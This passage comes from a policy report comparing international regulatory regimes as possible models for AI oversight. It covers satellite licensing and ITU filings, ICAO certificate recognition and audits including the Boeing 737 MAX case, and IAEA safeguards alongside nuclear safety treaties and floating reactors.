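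The FCC's main leverage was over Swarm's future business. On 7 March 2018 Serafini (2018), in *STA 0026-EX-ST-2018 Grant Set Aside*, told Swarm that the FCC had suspended another of the company's permissions while considering whether it was fit to hold a licence. In December Swarm admitted the violations, agreed to a five-year compliance plan and paid a $900,000 penalty. According to the FCC's *In the Matter of Swarm Technologies, Inc* (2018), the company had also carried out unauthorised tests with weather balloons, and had admitted the launch only after the FCC discovered it. *Statement of Commissioner Michael O'Rielly* supported the settlement but said the penalty was probably too small to deter anyone, and that the bad publicity was expected to be a stronger deterrent.

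This was a gap in enforcement, as with the iron off Haida Gwaii. The rule was clear, but the authority could punish the company only once it was too late to prevent the release. Antrix then asked its American clients to check with the FCC before sending satellites to India, and Spaceflight promised to check its customers' licences more carefully.

### Filing for more satellites than anyone will launch

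Falle and colleagues counted the satellites in ITU filings from 2017 to 2022, excluding constellations of fewer than ten and trying to exclude repeats. They found more than 300 constellations totalling over a million satellites. About 8,000 active satellites were in orbit when the team described its findings in *Over the past six years, governments proposed launching over one million satellites*, published in The Conversation.

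Rwanda made the largest filing in September 2021, for a constellation of 337,320 satellites called Cinnamon-937. Media reports linked it to E-Space, a company registered in France and founded by the American entrepreneur Greg Wyler. In June 2023 France filed for an E-Space constellation of 116,640 satellites, and a trade report from that month described the Rwandan network as scaled back.

Companies and governments may file for more satellites than they expect to launch because a large filing might attract investors, or secure frequencies that they can use later or sell. The practice is older than today's constellations. In the 1980s and 1990s, a company called Tongasat used filings by Tonga to obtain positions in geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above one point on the equator, and leased them to foreign operators.

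A company can also choose which government files for it. Norway, Germany and the United States have all filed for SpaceX, and Papua New Guinea has filed for the American company Omnispace. Governments differ in the fees they charge, how closely they examine a plan and how much they disclose about the company. Falle and colleagues compare the risk to flags of convenience in shipping. They do not accuse any of these governments of bad faith, and note that filing gives smaller countries a way into a growing industry. The risk also resembles that of sponsors of convenience in seabed mining.

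The arbitrage has limits, because a lenient filing state can give a company an early place in the queue but not the right to serve customers in other countries. O'Rielly insisted in his statement that anyone who wants to serve the American market must comply with FCC rules, and other countries can also refuse to let a foreign operator use their spectrum. These controls protect wealthy markets better than they prevent collisions, since a satellite barred from serving the United States can still hit an American one.

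### The milestones of 2019

In 2019 ITU members adopted a rule against holding unused frequencies. An operator already had seven years from filing to bring its frequencies into use. The new rule, which applies to certain frequency bands and services, requires it after that period to launch 10 per cent of the constellation within two years, 50 per cent within five and all of it within seven. If it misses a deadline, it keeps spectrum rights only in proportion to the number of satellites it has launched, as SpaceNews reported at the time.

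If the rule applied to all of Rwanda's filing, the operator would have to bring the frequencies into use by September 2028. It would then need 33,732 satellites in orbit by September 2030, 168,660 by 2033 and the full 337,320 by 2035. Nobody would lose rights for failing to build the constellation until the 2030 deadline, nine years after the filing.

Governments can file large claims as easily as they could before the rule, though the claims are now harder to keep. Of the million satellites that Falle and colleagues counted, governments filed for more than 900,000 after the rule was adopted. The rule's main purpose is to make the register reflect what is in orbit, and its first deadlines are recent, so these filings do not show that it has failed altogether. A British filing called VERA, for 882 satellites, had its first deadline in March 2026 and has others in 2029 and 2031, according to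 an ITU list.

ITU members closed more loopholes in 2023. They added rules for constellations that change after passing their last milestone, and a procedure for satellites whose orbits differ from those in their filings. They also revised the rules on the combined interference that several constellations cause to geostationary satellites. Splitting one constellation into several filings had made its interference look smaller. SpaceX had submitted its second-generation Starlink network in about 22 filings, and the ITU had advised against the practice without banning it.

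The volume of filings is still a problem. In November 2026 the ITU's members, meeting in Doha, gave its radio bureau more money and better tools to work through them, according to HeadTopics' *Satelliten-Boom* (2026). IT-Online's *ITU sets sights on the Moon* (2026) reported that the members also adopted the first resolution by the ITU's highest body on frequencies for lunar exploration, and that ten countries have already filed for such frequencies. The next conference to revise the Radio Regulations is in Shanghai in 2027, and about 80 per cent of its agenda concerns space, according to Broadband Breakfast's *ITU Secretary-General* (2026).

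### Activities that no agency clearly licenses

Most national space laws date from a time when companies launched satellites, communicated with them and took pictures of the Earth. Companies now want to refuel and repair satellites in orbit, remove debris, run space stations and mine asteroids. In the United States, a company that wanted to service another company's satellite would face this division of authority:

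| Part of the mission | US authority |
|---|---|
| Launch and re-entry | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) |
| Radio frequencies and debris precautions | FCC |
| Photographing the Earth | A licensing office in the Department of Commerce |
| Approaching, docking and repairing | No agency with clear general authority |

The FCC partly fills the last row by attaching conditions to the radio licence. Mondaq's *The US Office Of Space Commerce Seeks Industry Feedback* describes the FCC's 2023 and 2024 orders, which cover matters such as operating close to another spacecraft, as the most detailed federal guidance for servicing missions. But it is unusual for a radio regulator to supervise repairs, and the FCC has less authority over problems that have less to do with radio or debris. The FAA also reviews payloads, but only before launch, whereas Article VI requires continuing supervision.

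Asteroid mining also raises a question of ownership. The Outer Space Treaty forbids states to appropriate any part of a celestial body, but does not specify whether a company may own what it extracts. A US law of 2015 recognises such ownership for American citizens. It distinguishes between taking minerals and claiming territory, much as the American seabed law does. The Moon Agreement of 1979 would instead treat lunar resources as the common heritage of mankind, but no leading space power has ratified it. Rabitz adds that space mining could worsen orbital debris, so companies would need supervision even if their ownership were undisputed.

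### A certificate with no legal effect

American governments have been trying to close this gap since 2015, when Congress asked for a plan. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *Department of Commerce Takes Step Towards Mission Authorization* (2026), the Obama administration chose the Department of Transportation for the job, while Republicans in Congress preferred the Department of Commerce. A bill to give the job to Commerce nearly passed in 2018. The Biden administration sent Congress its own proposal in 2023, just as a House committee was about to consider a quite different bill, and the effort stalled again.

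In August 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Commerce to create a process for authorising novel missions. In March 2026 the department proposed a Space Commerce Certification, under which a company would submit one application and Commerce would coordinate the other agencies' reviews. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised a "presumption of approval".

By late 2026 this had become a voluntary pilot, and companies had until 5 October to propose missions for it. A certificate issued during the pilot has no direct legal effect, and the company still needs its ordinary licences from the FAA, the FCC and the remote sensing office, according to Mondaq's *Office Of Space Commerce Opens Pilot For Novel Space Mission Authorizations* (2026). Commerce could not stop a mission by withdrawing the certificate, so it is not really a licence, and it is hard to see how it could satisfy Article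 VI by itself.

Under the March proposal, the FCC could waive its debris requirements for a company that holds a certificate and complies with it (Mondaq, *Department Of Commerce Proposes ‘Space Commerce Certification’ Process*, 2026). An office that starts from a presumption of approval would then decide the question on which Swarm's application failed. A condition in the FCC licence would give the certificate some legal force, but would also make certification much less voluntary.

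Mondaq's *Cleared For Launch* (2026) argues that Commerce calls its certification process voluntary to avoid the public rulemaking that American administrative law normally requires. A company refused a certificate could challenge the process on that ground. Swope's *Does the Space Commerce Certification Create or Reduce Red Tape?* (2026) warns that the certificate may add to the uncertainty it is meant to reduce. Commerce argues that some of the activities involved have never been tried, so nobody can yet write sensible detailed rules for them, and that companies cannot wait years for the attempt.

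In June 2025, the European Commission proposed an EU Space Act that would set binding common rules on safety, cybersecurity and environmental impact from 2030. The rules would also apply to foreign operators that serve the European market. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have to agree on the text before it can become law. If they keep the provisions on foreign operators, a company would gain less by licensing its satellites in a lenient country.

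UN talks on space resources are less ambitious. A working group of the UN's space committee is meant to recommend principles under a work plan that runs to 2027. The principles would not bind states, which could license mining companies without waiting for them.

### State responsibility or a traffic authority

Defenders of the present system can point out that governments already have the powers they need. At least one state is responsible for every private satellite, and it can refuse a licence, attach conditions or prosecute. The FCC spotted the danger in Swarm's design before launch, without help from an international body. Few countries can launch satellites, so checks at their launch sites would cover nearly every operator. An international authority would also need to know where military satellites are, and governments are reluctant to disclose their locations.

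The main weakness of national licensing is that no regulator is responsible for the total number of satellites. Each regulator can find a constellation safe by itself even when all the constellations together make the orbit dangerous. Companies have proposed more than 1.7 million satellites in FCC filings alone, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Paper calls for satellite ceiling linked to brightness* (2026). In the Cambridge paper, Arjuna Sathiaseelan calls for a ceiling on satellite numbers linked to their brightness, because satellites interfere with astronomy. A single country could impose such a ceiling only on its own operators and on foreign operators that want to serve its market.

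The Outer Space Treaty offers little help with this. Article IX requires a state to consult other affected states if it has reason to believe its plans could cause harmful interference, but nobody decides the matter if they disagree.

A traffic authority could have modest powers. It might only collect tracking data and issue warnings, or it might write rules on which satellite must give way and leave states to enforce them. Such rules would also make the Liability Convention more useful, since breaking them would be good evidence of fault. A power to cap constellations or refuse individual satellites would be much harder to obtain, because governments would be giving up control over a valuable industry.

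Falle and colleagues would rather use the ITU than create a new body. They suggest limits on the size of constellations, higher fees for large filings, and bonds that operators get back once they remove their satellites from orbit. The ITU's great advantage is that its members can change the Radio Regulations without negotiating and ratifying a new treaty. But they work by consensus, and they have already rejected fees designed to discourage excessive filing. The priorities they agreed in Doha, as listed in IT-Online's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026), include satellite resilience but not collision prevention.

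None of these powers would have stopped Swarm unless India had checked before launch. States could fix this without a new authority by agreeing that no launch site will accept a satellite until the operator's own regulator confirms the licence. The check would still depend on the quality of that regulator, and the ITU does not audit national regulators as the international aviation body does.

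## Aircraft: national certificates that other states must recognise

The Convention on International Civil Aviation, signed in Chicago in 1944, requires states to recognise each other's aircraft and pilot certificates if these meet the minimum standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. Airlines could hardly fly abroad if every country on the route inspected the aircraft and examined the pilots again. ICAO has 193 member states, so countries outside the convention hardly matter. ICAO also audits national regulators, and some proposals for overseeing AI would copy these audits.

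### Who certifies what

Under Articles 31 and 32 of the Chicago Convention (FCDO, 1953), the state of registry issues or validates an aircraft's certificate of airworthiness and its crew's licences. Article 33 requires other parties to recognise these documents if the requirements behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum. If a Kenyan-registered airliner lands in Paris, French officials must accept Kenya's certificate unless Kenya's requirements are below that minimum. ICAO's annexes to the convention add a certificate for the airline itself, issued by its home state.

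Article 33 does not specify who decides whether a state's requirements meet the minimum, so in practice each state judges the others. Under an exception in the convention, a state may refuse to recognise pilot licences that its own nationals obtained abroad for flights over its territory. This limits pilots' ability to avoid a strict examiner at home by getting licensed elsewhere.

States can depart from the standards, but Article 38 requires a state that cannot or will not follow one to notify ICAO immediately, or within 60 days if ICAO has just amended the standard. ICAO's Council then informs the other members. An aircraft that did not meet an airworthiness standard when its state certified it must carry a list of its shortcomings with the certificate, and may enter another country only with that country's permission.

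The system therefore relies on states to report their own differences from ICAO standards, and many do this badly. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, which covers 2022 to 2024, found that just over 60 per cent of audited states have an effective system for identifying differences and notifying ICAO. About 80 per cent have difficulty publishing the significant ones in the manuals that foreign pilots use. If a state has filed no differences, other governments cannot tell whether it complies or has not checked.

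Leasing causes another problem, because an airline in one country often flies aircraft registered in another. A later amendment, Article 83 bis, allows the state of registry to transfer its duties to the airline's state. According to ICAO, most states that have ratified the amendment have not changed their laws properly to recognise these transfers, or have made agreements that fall below the minimum requirements. It can then be unclear which state should inspect the aircraft, because both may have valid powers over it and each may assume that the other is using them.

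### Why ICAO began to audit states

For its first fifty years, ICAO had no regular way to find out whether its members supervised their airlines. The convention required ICAO's Council to report infractions to the other members, but the Council could report only those it knew about. In 1995 some states complained about this, and ICAO started a voluntary programme to assess pilot licensing, aircraft operations and airworthiness. Its teams made 67 assessments in two years, and the results confirmed a worldwide problem, according to ICAO's *Evolution from voluntary assessment to mandatory audits*.

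Warwick reported that 85 states had asked for an audit under the voluntary programme and 70 had received one, with 30 follow-up visits. But a state could decline an audit to hide its problems. In 1997 the heads of national aviation authorities recommended mandatory audits, the ICAO Assembly agreed the next year, and the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme began on 1 January 1999. ICAO still needs a state's consent to send auditors, and obtains it through a standard memorandum that every member must sign without changes.

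ICAO has also made the results more public over time. At first only the assessed state saw them. From 1999 other members received a summary. From 2004 they received the whole report, and the public could read a summary. ICAO's stated reason is that states correct problems faster when others can see them.

### How a state earns its score

Auditors mark each question on a list as satisfactory, not satisfactory or not applicable. The edition used from 2022 to 2024 had 790 questions. The score, which ICAO calls effective implementation, is the percentage of applicable questions marked satisfactory. For example, if 700 questions apply to a country that builds no aircraft, and 490 are marked satisfactory, the country scores 70 per cent.

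The questions cover eight elements of a regulator's work. The worldwide averages, for the 159 states that ICAO had examined under its current method, changed as follows:

| Element | 2014 (%) | 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9 | 78.3 |
| Detailed regulations | 65.8 | 74.9 |
| Authorities and their functions | 60.8 | 72.6 |
| Qualified staff | 48.5 | 63.2 |
| Guidance and tools | 63.8 | 71.7 |
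| Licensing and certification | 69.4 | 74.0 |
| Surveillance of licence holders | 58.6 | 63.1 |
| Resolving safety problems | 55.1 | 57.1 |

The overall average rose from 62.5 to 68.7 per cent. The first five elements, which cover what a state has set up, rose by an average of 9.6 points, while the other three, which cover how the state uses it, rose by less than 4. States have found it easier to write rules and hire inspectors than to make airlines correct their faults. About 40 per cent of states still have no working procedure for fining, restricting or suspending an airline that ignores inspectors.

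A single percentage does not show such differences because every question counts equally, so a missing form lowers the score as much as a failure to inspect. ICAO now calculates separate scores for the last three elements and for a set of priority questions with a large effect on operational safety.

Scores can change quickly. Logistafrica's *Nigeria* reported that the country rose from 70.12 per cent in its 2023 audit to 91.45 per cent after a validation mission in April 2026. In such a mission, ICAO's experts check whether a state has corrected the failings found earlier. It is not a new audit and would not normally reveal whether something else had deteriorated in the meantime.

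Other scores are old. ICAO carried out only 20 activities under the programme in 2025, and seven were postponed, according to its *USOAP Insight* (2026). Its experts recorded 2,862 findings that year and closed 985. ICAO is considering a time limit on results but has not decided on one. By the end of 2024 it had never audited six members, including Somalia, South Sudan and Yemen, although the states it has examined account for 99 per cent of international traffic.

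Money is also a constraint. ICAO's *Internal Audit Report on the Aviation Safety Audit Process* warned that the regular budget included no money for maintaining the software that holds the audit results and the states' declared differences. ICAO had been paying developers partly out of occasional surpluses.

### What a significant safety concern triggers

ICAO's most serious finding is a "significant safety concern". ICAO makes this finding when a state lets a holder keep using a licence or certificate despite not meeting the minimum requirements, and this creates an immediate risk to international aviation. For example, a regulator might renew an airline's certificate knowing that the airline has no proper maintenance system.

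The state must then report regularly on its progress, and ICAO sends the technical details to every member so that each can take any action it thinks necessary. ICAO cannot suspend an airline's certificate or close a route. It stresses that its auditors examine governments, not airlines, and tells travellers to ask their own national authorities whether an airline is safe. A significant safety concern therefore has little direct effect until a country with a valuable market responds to it.

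### The American and European checks

The US aviation regulator, the FAA, set up its own assessment programme in 1992, seven years before ICAO's mandatory audits. FlightGlobal says the programme checks whether the safety regulators of countries that have bilateral aviation treaties with the United States meet ICAO's standards. The FAA places each country in one of two categories. Airlines from a country in the lower category may keep their existing American routes but cannot add new ones. Mexico was in the lower category from May 2021 to September 2023, so its airlines could not expand in their largest foreign market, regardless of how well each airline was run.

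In 1998 European countries began to share a database of foreign aircraft and airlines that had broken safety rules. Since 2006 the European Union has also published a list of banned airlines. *Partially Closed Skies* (Passport News, 2026) reports that the update of 9 June 2026 left 154 airlines on the list, down from 169 a year earlier, mainly because airlines and regulators had corrected deficiencies and the EU had lifted bans on whole countries. *Which airlines are banned in the European Union and why* (Delpero, 2026) explains that a banned airline cannot even fly over the EU. The list can also include airlines that have never flown there, to warn people who might board them elsewhere.

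Both checks are compatible with Article 33, since a state need not recognise a certificate that falls below ICAO's minimum. But the country making this judgment is not neutral, since its own airlines may compete on the same routes. The effect of its decision also grows with the size of its market. A small state could ban American airlines on the same legal ground, but it would probably suffer more from the ban than the airlines would.

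These checks have the advantage of supplying the penalty that ICAO lacks. They also use ICAO's standards, so much the same work can help a regulator leave the lower American category, end a European ban and raise its audit score.

### Whether the checks prevent accidents

The evidence that audits or bans have reduced accidents is weak. ICAO's analysis compares the number of fatal accidents each year from 1975 to 2024 with a projection that applies the lowest accident rate from 1975 to 1999 to each year's traffic. The actual number fell while the projected number rose with traffic, and ICAO credits its audits "together with other contributing factors".

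ICAO's comparison cannot separate the effect of the audits from other factors because it has no group of unaudited states. Aircraft, navigation and pilot training all improved over the same decades, and accident rates would probably have continued to fall without any audits. A better test would compare the accident records of states that ICAO audited early with those of states it audited late. The EU's bans allow a similar test, although fatal accidents are so rare that even a real effect could be hard to detect.

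ICAO also interprets the results of repeat audits as a positive effect of the programme. Between 2014 and 2024, 50 results were higher than the state's previous one, by an average of 20.8 points, and 39 were lower, by an average of 15.3. However, 44 per cent of these results were lower, and a higher score means that a regulator has better procedures, not necessarily that there are fewer crashes.

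### The Boeing 737 MAX

The audits and bans deal mainly with states that have weak regulators, but the worst recent failure of mutual recognition began with the strongest regulator, the FAA. In 2017 it certified the Boeing 737 MAX as a new version of an airliner that had been flying since the 1960s. The MAX included new software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high.

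FAA (2022) later listed the software's faults. The software relied on a single sensor, so one wrong reading could activate it. It could also reset itself and push the nose down again after the pilots had corrected it, and it could move the tail surface further than was safe.

Regulators elsewhere had relied largely on the FAA's review when they accepted the design. The duty of recognition in Article 33 covers the certificates of individual aircraft, while approval of a design depends on agreements between regulators and on the willingness of smaller states to follow larger ones. Indonesia and Ethiopia certified the aircraft on their own registers and were responsible for them under the convention, but neither had examined the software in the way the FAA was supposed to.

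Lion Air Flight 610 crashed near Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive that added instructions to the flight manual for pilots to follow if a tail surface moved without their command, according to the FAA's *Joint Authorities Technical Review* (2019). Other aircraft of the same model stayed in service. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after leaving Addis Ababa, killing another 157 people.

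Other regulators then stopped waiting for the FAA. China and Indonesia grounded the aircraft on 11 March. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA) followed on 12 March, while Boeing's chief executive still insisted it was safe. Canada acted on 13 March, and the FAA a few hours later. The other governments did not need permission from ICAO or the United States, because each controls its own airspace and register. Overlapping powers were useful in this case because the FAA, which had the most reason to defend the original decision, could not keep the aircraft flying elsewhere.

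### What the joint review found

In April 2019 the FAA announced a review of its work by outsiders, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR). According to Bellamy (2019), the members came from the FAA, NASA, and the aviation authorities of Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, Europe, Indonesia, Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The JATR delivered its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), on 11 October.

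*FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system* (Shepardson and Freed, 2019) reported the panel's finding that nobody had assessed MCAS as a complete system in the documents sent to the FAA. The information was scattered across separate documents. According to Insurance Journal (2019), the FAA had also assigned too few specialists to the project, and they did not know enough about what the software did.

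Boeing's own staff did much of the certification work. The FAA authorises manufacturers' employees to approve parts of a design on its behalf, and the panel found signs of "undue pressures" on those at Boeing. AIN (2019) reported that the panel concluded the FAA, with little involvement and little awareness of MCAS, could not properly assess the certification activities Boeing proposed. Delegation is generally difficult in this way because a regulator has to understand a system fairly well before it can judge who should check it.

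A foreign regulator that accepted the FAA's approval therefore also accepted the work of Boeing employees, whom it did not supervise and probably could not identify. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* said the findings damaged the FAA's long-established position as the leading regulator.

ICAO's audits would probably not have caught the fault. Auditors can ask whether a state has procedures for certifying designs and supervising the people it delegates work to, but they do not examine a particular aircraft's software. Delegation is a weak point in other states too. In its 2022–2024 report, ICAO estimated that just under half of its members have no effective process for supervising those who carry out safety tasks on their behalf.

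### Foreign validation since the crashes

Before 2019, other regulators would usually have accepted the FAA's finding that Boeing had fixed an aircraft. For the MAX, EASA insisted on reviewing the design itself. The FAA lifted its grounding on 18 November 2020, but EASA waited until late January 2021 and set its own conditions. In China the MAX did not carry passengers again until January 2023. Patrick Ky, EASA's director at the time, said the agency would take a larger part in reviewing American designs in future.

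The United States also tightened its own procedures in December 2020, when Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to tell the FAA more about safety-critical systems and protects employees who certify on the FAA's behalf from interference. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 on 5 January 2024, the FAA grounded the affected aircraft the next day. This faster response is only modest evidence that the FAA has changed, because the manufacturing fault was much easier to recognise than a software problem.

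More foreign review delays new aircraft, duplicates work and could help a regulator favour its home manufacturer, which is a real concern because most large airliners come from one American and one European company. Not every country could carry out such reviews, either. ICAO reports that 45 per cent of states do not ensure that their aviation or accident investigation authorities can recruit and keep enough qualified technical staff. A second review of the most critical systems by a few large regulators would catch some errors without unreasonable delay or duplication, but smaller states would still have to rely on other countries' reviews.

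### Why recognition mostly works

Recognition works mainly because airlines lose money without it. An airline barred from Europe or the United States loses routes and complains to its government. This pressure gives the standards a force that the London parties' resolutions on ocean fertilisation lack. The pressure is weaker on an airline that flies only at home or to countries that ban no airlines, and putting it on the EU's list of banned airlines may do little more than warn foreign passengers.

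The common technical standard matters almost as much. Because ICAO has written down the minimum, regulators can argue about whether Kenya or Indonesia meets it, and a state that fails can find out what to correct. A small state can also delegate inspections to a regional body, although it remains responsible for the result. ICAO has begun to assess these bodies, and the East African one was the first assessed under ICAO's revised programme, in October 2024.

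Market pressure is much less useful against a state that the others depend on. No government seriously considered refusing all American certificates after the MAX crashes, because that would have stopped a large part of the world's air traffic. Governments could ground one type of aircraft and ask to see more of the FAA's work. The FAA chose to invite the outside review, and was not bound by its recommendations.

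Finally, a plane crash attracts investigators and reporters within hours, whereas damage to the deep seabed may go unnoticed for years. But regulators also need to learn from near misses, which are easier to overlook. Only 44 per cent of states have an independent accident investigation authority, and 38 per cent have a process for effectively investigating serious incidents short of an accident.

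## Nuclear reactors: national safety licences and international safeguards

National regulators control reactor safety. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mostly advises them; it does not license reactors and cannot shut one down. Its safety standards bind only its own programmes, as the IAEA's *Legal and Institutional Issues of Transportable Nuclear Power Plants* explains, and each government decides whether to write them into national law. IAEA inspectors also check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, a job known as safeguards. Anyone proposing an "IAEA for AI" has to choose whether the new body would copy the agency's safety advice, its safeguards inspections or both.

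The division between national safety licensing and international safeguards is fairly clear for reactors on land, because they stay in the country that licensed them. But companies now want to put reactors on barges and merchant ships, which can cross borders.

### How inspectors check nuclear material

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 requires its parties, except the five nuclear powers it recognises, to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. Those five (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) have voluntary agreements under which the IAEA inspects only civilian facilities that they offer.

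Inspectors start with the state's own accounts of what material it holds, where it is, and what each facility receives and ships. If a power station starts the year with 300 fuel assemblies, receives 60 and ships 40, inspectors should find 320. They compare the records, count the assemblies and use radiation detectors to confirm that they contain real fuel. If they find only 318, the state must explain what happened to the other two.

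Uranium in powder or liquid form is harder to account for. Inspectors weigh containers and send samples to a laboratory, but every measurement has some error, which may be enough to explain a small shortfall at a large plant. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of about 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly the amount needed for a first bomb.

Between visits the agency relies on cameras and seals. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container but does not prevent it. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, count about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. This is an average of just over two per facility, so the equipment has to monitor facilities for most of the year.

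Inspectors report their findings to the IAEA's Director General, who reports to its Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states. If the Board finds that a state has broken its agreement, it can refer the case to the UN Security Council, as it did with Iran in 2006. The Council then decides whether to impose sanctions, which any of the five recognised nuclear powers can veto.

Checking declared material does not reveal material that a state has hidden. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while passing its ordinary inspections. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it must also report on its uranium mines, its fuel research and its manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can visit undeclared places at short notice, usually 24 hours, and take swabs of dust that may contain traces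 of enriched uranium. The protocol is optional, and inspectors have much weaker powers to look for secret work in states that have refused it.

### A safety treaty without penalties

The *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (IAEA, 1994), the main treaty on reactor safety, leaves licensing to states. Each party must prohibit running a nuclear power plant without a licence, and must have a regulator that can inspect plants and suspend or revoke licences. The regulator must be effectively separate from any body that promotes nuclear energy. The International Seabed Authority, which both promotes and regulates mining, would not meet this requirement. The IAEA also has a duty to promote nuclear energy, but the conflict matters less because it grants no licences.

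The convention requires parties to report on their own performance at least every three years. Other governments send written questions, and delegates then discuss the answers confidentially in groups. The convention, which its preamble describes as an "incentive Convention", has no penalties and no court. Parties that disagree about its meaning must consult each other at a meeting.

The Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2026) describes mixed results from the review held in Vienna that April. Governments had asked 5,481 written questions and answered all but 79, but 13 of the 98 parties sent no national report and 33 asked no questions. None of the 13 has a nuclear power station, so the missing reports are weak evidence about reactor safety. China, which has many reactors, submitted its report late. The review groups also still differed in how they judged countries, despite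 new checklists meant to make them consistent.

Other governments have less power over a weak nuclear regulator than over a weak aviation regulator. A power station on land can operate without their acceptance, so they have little to withhold.

The convention also has gaps in membership and enforcement. Iran, which operates a reactor at Bushehr, is not a party. Ukraine is a party, but Russian forces occupy its Zaporizhzhia plant. The UK government complained in its *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) that this prevents Ukraine's authorities from exercising effective control. Ukraine's regulator has the legal power to license the plant but cannot enforce its decisions there.

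### Why the response to Fukushima was a declaration

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to three meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and more than 160,000 people had to leave their homes. In December 2013 Switzerland proposed an amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety. It would have required countries to design and build plants to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases causing long-term contamination outside the site. According to the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015), the same objectives would also have applied to existing plants, to identify and make suitable improvements. Improving existing plants would have been the expensive part because many reactors were decades old.

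The parties voted by a two-thirds majority in 2014 to hold a conference on the proposal. The one-day conference met in Vienna on 9 February 2015. The United States and Russia opposed the amendment, according to diplomats cited in *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact* (Nasralla, 2015). Its opponents argued that national parliaments would take years to ratify it, and that a stricter treaty might put off countries already reluctant to submit to peer review.

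The convention allowed a vote, but the conference had agreed to proceed by consensus. With 77 parties, adoption would have needed 52 votes. The amendment would have taken effect only after 58 parties ratified it, and only for those that did. Rafael Grossi, the Argentine ambassador who chaired the conference and now heads the IAEA, warned against a "two tiered" system.

The delegates instead adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety. It contains much of the Swiss objective for new plants, but owners of existing plants need only make "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements. Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition* pointed out that the declaration does not require these owners to install backup systems to contain contamination. The declaration is a political commitment and is not legally binding.

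Hans Wanner, head of the Swiss nuclear regulator ENSI, called the declaration a success for Switzerland and for safety worldwide in his agency's own account, *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*. But Bloomberg quoted him as saying that the goal of improving safety worldwide "wasn't achieved". Both views are defensible. The principles entered the review process at once, without the long wait for ratification that has delayed the London Protocol's amendment on ocean fertilisation, but each government decides what is practicable at its own plants. In 2026 the parties found that national reports confirmed "continued alignment" with the declaration, which is weak evidence because governments write the reports themselves.

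### The floating plant at Pevek

The convention covers only "land-based" civil power plants. It therefore excludes the *Akademik Lomonosov*, a Russian barge whose two reactors supply a town on the Arctic coast much as a land-based plant would.

Tugs towed the barge, which has no engine, to the port of Pevek, where it has produced electricity since 2019. Each reactor generates about 35 megawatts. Digges (2026), in *Floating nuclear power was a Russian curiosity*, reports that construction took 13 years instead of the planned four. Röben (2025), in *Ocean Power*, gives an estimated cost of about $574 million. Spent fuel stays on board until tugs take the plant away for refuelling.

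Russia built the plant, licensed it and moored it in its own waters, so no other country had to approve its operation. Its owner, the state company Rosatom, had planned to load the fuel in St Petersburg. Diplomatic pressure from Norway and other neighbours led Rosatom to have the barge towed empty to Murmansk and fuelled there, which kept a fuelled reactor out of the Baltic.

An American nuclear plant on a converted cargo ship, the *Sturgis*, had operated for nine years, starting in the 1960s, in the Panama Canal Zone, which the United States then controlled. Rosatom now plans four more floating units for a mine in Chukotka, the region around Pevek. The Chinese shipbuilder Wison is building the first two hulls, but Russian yards install the reactors, so one regulator still oversees the nuclear work.

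### Who decides when a reactor crosses a border

In one likely case, a supplier builds a floating nuclear plant in one country and moors it in another, the host state. In the other, a nuclear-powered merchant ship visits foreign ports.

| Question | Floating plant moored abroad | Nuclear-powered merchant ship |
|---|---|---|
| Who licenses the reactor? | The host state's nuclear regulator | The flag state |
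| Who checks the hull and crew? | The flag state, if the plant counts as a ship | The flag state |
| Who can keep it out? | The host state | Each port state |
| Who writes the ship safety rules? | The IMO, but its main treaty may not apply | The IMO |
| Who checks for diversion to weapons? | The IAEA, under the host state's agreement | The IAEA, under the agreement of the state responsible for the fuel |

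In its study of exported plants, the IAEA assumed that the host state would regulate the plant, whether the supplier or a local company ran it. The IAEA also notes in slides that nuclear law has gaps for plants that leave the factory already fuelled. A fuelled reactor under tow is shut down, but it still contains radioactive material and passes countries that had no part in licensing it.

Maritime law does not settle whether a floating nuclear plant is a ship, and UNCLOS does not define the word. Röben thinks a barge can qualify, partly because the Russian authorities consider that the *Akademik Lomonosov* meets the construction standard for a ship. If the plant is a ship, the flag state has its usual duties and can claim freedom of navigation for it. If it is an installation, jurisdiction depends on where it is, and the coastal state has authority over it within its 200-mile zone.

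The answer also affects which safety rules apply. The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), the IMO's main safety treaty, covers international voyages but exempts ships "not propelled by mechanical means". Some scholars argue that a barge pulled by tugs is mechanically propelled. Röben rejects this reading as strained, and concludes that the mandatory codes on dangerous goods, nuclear cargo and polar waters do not apply either. A towed floating plant could therefore cross an ocean outside the rules that cover a ship carrying spent fuel. A plant with its own engine would come under SOLAS on an international voyage.

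States along the route cannot simply ban the passage, but under UNCLOS they can direct nuclear-powered ships and ships carrying nuclear cargo into particular sea lanes through their territorial waters. They can also require documents and the special precautions set by international agreements, though UNCLOS does not specify which agreements. Röben suggests that the supplier's country keep its flag on the plant and accept responsibility until delivery, which would fit the UNCLOS limits on changing flag during a voyage.

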